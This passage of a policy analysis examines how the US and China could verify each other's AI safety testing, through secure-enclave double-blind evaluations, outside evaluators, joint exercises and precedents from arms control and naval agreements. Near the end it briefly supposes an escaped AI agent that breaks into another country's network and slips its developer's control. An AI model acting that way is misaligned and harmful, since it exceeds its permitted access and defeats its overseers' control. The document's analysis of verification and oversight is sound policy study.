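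Daley cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't show that leaks could be filtered for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The statistical methods that governments already use for sensitive data can also leak information. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot in which secure hardware added up figures from two sites without either seeing the other's raw numbers. The system added random noise to each total and hid any result below 5. At the pilot's setting, the noise in a simple count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Someone who obtained the same count twelve times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers to reduce the error to about 0.4.

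Those safeguards suit large numbers. If a country tested only four frontier models in a year, the pilot's rule would hide the one figure the other side wanted.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator could run the tests and certify only that they took place. Its certificate would be stronger evidence than a sealed record, because people with a reputation to lose would have chosen the tasks. Until recently, though, either the evaluator had to show the developer its questions or the developer had to hand over the model.

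In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid that choice. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure enclave, hardware that keeps data encrypted to outsiders while a program processes it. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Google couldn't see the model's answers either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software. One evaluation used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

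*Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report on the pilots, says the enclave supplies two low-level guarantees, and that the partners had to build the double-blind procedure on top of them. For now, the method works best on small jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enclaves as better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to verifying the training of a whole frontier model.

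Beijing would have a more basic objection, because the MLCommons test ran on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Harack thinks such technology is probably adequate for commercial models, but doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A Chinese official might reasonably ask how an American cloud company would protect a Chinese model from the NSA. The evaluator would still learn the results. A state could also submit a tamer model than the one it meant to release, unless a fingerprint showed that the two were the same.

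Choosing the evaluator would be difficult too. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted the ways of checking compliance in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 cases. In agreements among many states, they did so in 53 per cent of cases and otherwise relied on a body created by the treaty or an existing outside body.

There is no obvious neutral verifier for AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, Britain and Singapore, but not China. Singapore's institute has at least run a double-blind test, and Beijing might find that institute easier to accept than an American or British one.

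### Joint exercises on a harmless model

Two governments could also practise together on a model that neither needs to protect. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tested secure enclaves this way, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, each side supplied a made-up version of its material, a researcher wrote the test program using those stand-ins, and both sides read and approved the program before it ran on the real files.

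The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were friendly and all on the same call. *Auditor in a box*, a working paper on automated audits in general, treats deciding what the machine should do, and what happens when it is wrong, as the same problem for a friendly laboratory and for two distrustful states.

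An American and a Chinese team could each test the same old model and compare scores. If one team found far less than the other, it would know its methods were weak, which it couldn't learn from a sealed record. But the exercise would expose some of each team's techniques. In the 2024 trial, the outside researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a new model. A state could also test carefully in the exercise and carelessly at home.

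Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 test ban. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. Open weights would make separate exercises simple, since teams in both countries could test the same models without meeting.

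### Are the two sides equally visible?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using whistleblowers and interviews to check how developers work. Both would probably reveal more in America than in China, so they would not give the two governments the same confidence. An American employee who learns that a laboratory has skipped its tests can go to a newspaper or to Congress. Lawsuits can force companies to produce internal documents, and listed companies must tell investors about serious problems. A Chinese employee has fewer outlets, because the state controls the press and can treat a leak as a breach of state secrets.

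This affects how much each side can learn from silence. Suppose each government starts out 50 per cent sure that the other is testing as promised. Suppose also that the press would expose a skipped test within a year 60 per cent of the time in the United States and 10 per cent of the time in China. These figures are invented. After a year without a scandal, Beijing's confidence rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)

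or 71 per cent. Washington's rises only to 53 per cent.

Suppose the two sides also opened sealed records at random, with a one-in-four chance of catching a faked one. After a year with no scandal and no bad record, Beijing's confidence that the other side is keeping its promise would reach 77 per cent, and Washington's would reach 60. The equal procedure helps both but hardly narrows the gap. China would have to open more records than the United States to give Washington as much confidence as Beijing has.

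Washington can download many of China's best models and test them itself, while Beijing can at most query a closed American model from outside. If a downloaded model helps with a cyberattack on the first request, that suggests its developer tested it badly or ignored the results. American companies are more open about testing than the American government, so if governments promise to do the testing, Beijing may find it hard to confirm that the NSA did any.

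Espionage fills some of these gaps, and earlier arms control treaties accepted it in part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a clause from the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missile systems, under which each side used "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether anyone inside ran a test. To learn that, a government would need an informant, an intercepted message or a stolen file. No state is likely to promise not to interfere with those methods, and stealing the test log would also reveal the scores that were meant to stay secret.

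Intelligence is hard to use in a complaint because an accusation can expose the source. Sealed records would help. If an informant told Washington that a Chinese laboratory had skipped its tests, American officials could ask to open the laboratory's record without explaining why. If they also asked to open a few others at random every year, Beijing would have trouble telling which request followed a tip.

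## How have equal rules between unequal powers worked in the past?

The most successful equal rules between rivals have dealt with dangers that are easy to see, such as a warship steering straight at a rival's ship. Other agreements gave states identical duties on matters that are much harder to monitor, such as missile targets, biological research and hacking. The table compares seven arrangements.

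| Arrangement | How unequal the parties were | Equal duty | What stayed undisclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, US and Soviet Union, 1972 | Similar overall, with different strengths | Keep clear of each other's ships, stage no mock attacks, meet yearly | Missions and capabilities | Fewer incidents, and yearly reviews for decades |
| Maritime consultation agreement, US and China, 1998 | US far stronger | Meet to discuss safety at sea | Missions and capabilities | Meetings with gaps, and continued dangerous encounters |
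| Memoranda on military encounters, US and China, 2014 | US stronger, with a shrinking lead | Follow common rules when ships or aircraft meet | Missions and most plans | Yearly reviews, but a surge in risky intercepts from 2021 |
| Pledge on nuclear targeting, US and China, 1998 | US had many times more warheads | Don't aim at each other | The actual targets | Outsiders can't tell |
| Missile launch notices, China and Russia, 2009 | Russia had many times more warheads | Warn of certain launches | How the missiles performed | Extended to 2030 |
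| Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention | From superpowers to states with no relevant laboratories | Report laboratories and defence programmes | Most research findings | Just over half of members file |
| Understanding on commercial cyber theft, US and China, 2015 | US companies had more secrets to steal | Don't steal trade secrets for one's own companies | Spying operations | Fewer known thefts, then a relapse |

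### Ships and aircraft

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped and pointed weapons at each other, and aircraft buzzed ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes over the American carrier Essex crashed into the sea, killing its crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how such episodes led to the agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. The agreement did not limit either fleet, but it required captains to remain "well clear" of the other side's ships and barred both sides from simulating attacks or performing aerobatics over them. Each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

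The Soviet navy had more submarines and 25 cruisers to America's nine, while the US navy had better technology and more carrier power. Because the two navies were strong in different ways, the agreement is a weak test of how equal rules work between unequal powers. The European Leadership Network lists eleven other NATO countries that signed similar agreements with Moscow, including Norway, Portugal and Greece, whose navies were far smaller than the Soviet one. The list doesn't show how Soviet ships treated them after they signed.

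In the Incidents at Sea talks, Moscow wanted a fixed distance that each side's ships and aircraft must keep from the other's. The Americans refused, so the agreement told them to keep "well clear", which left the distance to each captain's judgment. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs settled the text in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. Neither navy had to explain what its ships were doing. Before the first annual review in 1973, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral Weinel, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

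Pedrozo reports that within two years the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year. Relations between the superpowers were improving then, so the drop can't all be due to the agreement. Its record when relations were tense is better evidence of its effect. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

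In April 1980, a few months after Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents around its ship Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The Navy's top admiral considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, talked officials out of it by arguing that a postponement might let Moscow claim a breach and demand new terms, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans went but declined the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks.

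The Soviet Navy also interfered with the American and Japanese recovery effort after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Washington protested through the agreement's procedure and, according to the American admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet, the harassment stopped. That year Navy Secretary John Lehman said that the Soviets had stopped practices the Americans raised at the reviews, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Nearly all this testimony comes from American officers, but they had little reason to flatter the Soviet Navy in 1983.

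The Soviet Navy seems to have valued the agreement partly for the status that came with equal treatment, which gave it a reason to comply. One American delegate told Winkler that the Americans saw the agreement as a technical matter, while the Soviet Navy saw a bilateral relationship with the US Navy that set it apart from the other Soviet services.

The rules covered only the high seas. In 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea to challenge a Soviet claim that foreign warships needed permission to pass, and Soviet ships rammed both, according to a book review published by Air University. The two governments settled the legal dispute the following year. The naval reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, and the U.S. Navy held one with Russia in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

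#### The United States and China at sea

The 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese defence ministries set up regular consultations but no rules for how captains should behave. American officials had rejected calls for an agreement on the 1972 model. Pedrozo, a navy lawyer who advised the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, defended that decision in 2012. He counted 102 American surface warships to China's 75, and 11 carriers to none. He objected that equal rules would force the US Navy to treat China's as an equal, "something which it clearly is not", and that the prestige might win the Chinese navy a larger budget.

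Pedrozo thus saw the same prestige that had helped restrain the Soviet Navy as a disadvantage for the leading state. But China's fleet has since overtaken the American one in number of ships, though not in carriers. Leading states can have reason to want rules that they rejected when their lead was larger.

Washington did accept some common rules with Beijing in two 2014 memoranda, two years after Pedrozo wrote. One set out how ships should behave when they meet, and a 2015 annex extended it to aircraft. The other provided for sharing news of major defence policies and observing some exercises. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the two countries' understandings "ambiguous and voluntary", though one provides for a yearly assessment of incidents.

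Neither set of arrangements stopped dangerous encounters. The 2001 collision near Hainan came three years after the 1998 agreement, and the two sides held a special meeting under that agreement five months after the collision. In September 2018, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

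Beijing suspended the consultations in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When they resumed in 2024, VOV World reported that the last round had been in December 2021. The surge in intercepts began before the suspension, so the loss of the meetings can't have started it. Intercepts then declined after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, several months before the consultations resumed. This suggests Chinese pilots were responding more to their leaders' wishes than to the talks.

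The meetings have since become regular again. In November 2025, officers from both sides reviewed typical encounters and how well each side had followed the 2014 rules, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). They met again in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). The Chinese navy said both sides talked "on the basis of equality and respect", according to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026).

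These rules achieved less than those of 1972, and Pedrozo attributes this to conflicting aims, which is a better explanation than the quality of the meetings. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail freely across the world's oceans, and both had come to see their games of chicken as foolish. China, by contrast, wants the United States to end its surveillance within 200 nautical miles of the Chinese coast. If Chinese commanders think the danger of a close pass may persuade the Americans to stay away, a rule against such passes deprives them of a means of pressure.

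A naval agreement can also fail to cover the ships that cause incidents. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in its path. Pedrozo says that nearby Chinese government vessels directed them. Jones (2019), an American naval officer, wants the two governments to sign the 1998 agreement again at a higher level, following the 1972 model. Pedrozo doubts that even an agreement between governments would have prevented the 2009 incident.

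### Nuclear targets and missile launches

In June 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. A missile crew can change its missile's target in minutes, and neither side could inspect the other's settings. The pledge probably changed even less on the Chinese side. As Zhao (2020) notes in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*, China has reportedly kept its nuclear warheads apart from its land-based missiles. The announcement signalled good relations, but no public evidence shows whether either government kept the pledge, and a violation would have left none.

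The 2009 agreement between China and Russia covers missile and rocket launches, which both countries can see. Each must warn the other before launching a ballistic missile with a range of over 2,000 kilometres in the other's general direction. For Russia those directions run from north-east to south, and for China from west to north-east. The duty also covers all space rockets. In the first five years, either side could withhold notice of a missile launch "in exceptional cases", and in the next five it could do so for at most two a year. The notices are secret, and Russia may not pass China's on to anyone else.

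These exceptions let China try out the duty before it became strict. In December 2020 the two governments extended the agreement by ten years. Russia's foreign ministry said the agreement had "proven to be efficient", according to TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says*. The notices are secret, so outsiders can't count the unannounced launches, but the extension is some evidence that both governments found the arrangement worth keeping.

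#### Why China would warn Russia but not the United States

Both governments credit political trust for their launch notification agreement. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Agree on Launch Notification* reported that they signed it during a visit by Vladimir Putin, as part of a large package of economic and political deals. China's foreign ministry presented the extension as proof of a high level of strategic partnership, according to CGTN (2021). The two countries' earlier agreements fit this explanation, though governments would offer it whatever their reasons. China and Russia had promised in 1994 not to target each other, and in 1996 they agreed with three Central Asian states on ways to reassure one another about troops near their borders.

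Military secrecy is another possible explanation. Zhao writes that Beijing fears American missile defences could intercept the few Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. If Washington knew when China would test a missile, it could send ships and aircraft to record the flight, and the recordings might help it design better defences. But China usually has to close the airspace before a test anyway. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and gave Washington some advance notice, which the Pentagon welcomed. Beijing was willing to share that information once, but it has refused a standing duty to do so.

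Zhao adds that Chinese leaders can't be seen to begin arms control talks under American pressure. Russia wasn't publicly demanding that China join anything in 2009. The wider dispute over American patrols near China is another obstacle. Kühn and Williams read Beijing's slogan that crisis prevention should come before crisis management as a complaint about those patrols. China's launch notification agreement with Russia involved no such dispute.

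This partly restores the case for Wu Riqiang's explanation that a weak nuclear power avoids procedures until it feels secure. China in 2009 was also much weaker than Russia, but it had little reason to expect a Russian first strike. Weakness may therefore matter to Chinese leaders only when they think a rival might exploit it. If so, good relations and a secure arsenal could each make them more willing to accept procedures, but the China-Russia case can't show how much of one would make up for a lack of the other.

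### Yearly declarations on biology

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, and in 1991 they widened the list of subjects. Governments are supposed to report by 15 April on subjects including their highest-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The commitment is political, and nobody checks the declarations. Roughly 70 of about 165 members filed them in the early 2010s, and more recently around 100 of some 185 have done so.

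The same form takes some countries much more work than others. The United States has to describe a large defence programme, while a country with no relevant laboratories can declare that it has nothing to report. Yet many of the countries that don't file are small states with little to hide. Their officials may be short of time or see no benefit, and the other members do little about missing forms.

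A completed form doesn't prove compliance either. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while it ran its secret weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed far more about that programme than the declarations did. Russia acknowledged the programme in its 1992 declaration, under a new heading for past activities. American officials still call Russia's later filings incomplete.

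### Commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity, hold high-level talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The US government said it didn't steal secrets for American companies, so it believed only China had to change. Both governments remained free to spy for national security.

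The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that known break-ins by groups based in China had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to a handful. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents' promise. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also fighting corruption in the armed forces, and a military reorganisation at the end of 2015 brought their hacking units under tighter control. Just before the 2015 summit, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions. The understanding may only have confirmed a change that these pressures had already produced.

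Some of the decline may also not be real, because FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and Chinese hackers may have become stealthier. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies within weeks of the summit. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he thought the number of attacks had fallen sharply since 2015. American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers the following month. By then the twice-yearly talks had lapsed and the two countries were in a trade war.

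### What might explain the differences

The next table compares the seven arrangements on four conditions that might explain their records. The first table covers inequality, a fifth possible explanation.

| Arrangement | Regular meetings of working officers | Shared physical danger | Breaches easy to see | Political relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good at first, then often bad |
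| Maritime consultation, 1998 | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Yes | Uneven |
| Encounter rules, 2014 | Yes, with gaps | Yes | Yes | Worsening until late 2023 |
| Nuclear targeting, 1998 | No | Slight | No | Good at signing |
| Launch notices, 2009 | Not public | Slight | Mostly | Close |
| Biological declarations | Mainly diplomats | No | No | Uneven |
| Cyber theft, 2015 | Senior officials, for about two years | No | Partly | Worsening |

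Regular meetings seem to have helped the American and Soviet navies because officers could raise a specific complaint and hear a year later what had changed. According to a review carried by Khabarhub, Winkler's history treats the annual reviews, and the use of naval attachés instead of diplomats to pass on complaints, as essential to making the agreement last. American and Chinese officers have also met for years, with much less effect. Meetings may be as much a result of good relations as a cause, since Beijing has cancelled them when it was angry.

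Shared danger doesn't distinguish the good records from the bad ones either. Both naval relationships involved it, and China and Russia have kept giving notice of launches that rarely endanger anyone. The naval relationships differed in whether both sides wanted the danger to end.

Ease of observation better explains which arrangements worked. The two with the best records cover ships and missile launches, while those covering targets, laboratories and hacking left much room for doubt. Radar and satellites can show a government that a launch took place without the promised notice. But visibility didn't prevent risky Chinese intercepts, many of which the Americans filmed. Being able to see a breach makes it easier to prove, which matters only if the side at fault cares about the accusation.

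Political relations explain the Chinese cases fairly well, including the launch notices, the cancelled consultations and the relapse in hacking. They poorly explain the 1972 agreement, which survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of an airliner. Naval officers remained in charge of its rules, and both navies wanted to keep them.

Equal rules do not always work worse when the powers are more unequal. The most equal pair has the best record, but China and Russia renewed their agreement despite a very large gap in warheads. Inequality seems to matter most when the weaker state sees the stronger one as a threat, or when the stronger one thinks equal treatment would give away status.

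### How far these cases can support a conclusion about AI

Seven cases are too few to test five explanations, especially when four are between the United States and China and two of those share the same meetings. If the 1972 agreement and the launch notices count as clear successes and the other five cases do not, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 4 to 71 per cent. Even that wide interval assumes a random sample, whereas these are well-known cases chosen because they resemble current proposals. The set also leaves out procedures that one side refused, so it can show little about how often unequal powers reach agreement.

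The cases still show what can happen, though not how likely it is with AI. The Soviet biological declarations show that a state can file the required paperwork while breaking the underlying rule. The launch notices show that China will accept a standing duty to warn a stronger power, at least a friendly one.

The comparison with ships fits some AI duties better than others. When an escaped AI agent breaks into another country's network, the victim may find traces of it, much as a crew sees a ship coming too close. Officers could discuss such a case at a yearly review without explaining how the agent works. A statement that a laboratory tested a model is more like the biological declarations, since the other government usually has nothing to check it against unless the developer has published the weights.

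Hacking is the closest precedent for AI incidents, because both can be hard to trace and governments have reasons to keep what they know about them secret. The 2015 record suggests that an equal promise can accompany a real change in behaviour without being its main cause, and that the change may not last once the pressure behind it fades. But Beijing profited from stealing trade secrets, while neither government benefits from an AI agent that its developer can't control. In that respect, AI accidents look more like the collisions of the 1960s. An intrusion that a government ordered and then blamed on a runaway agent would look more like the cargo ships' blocking of the Impeccable.
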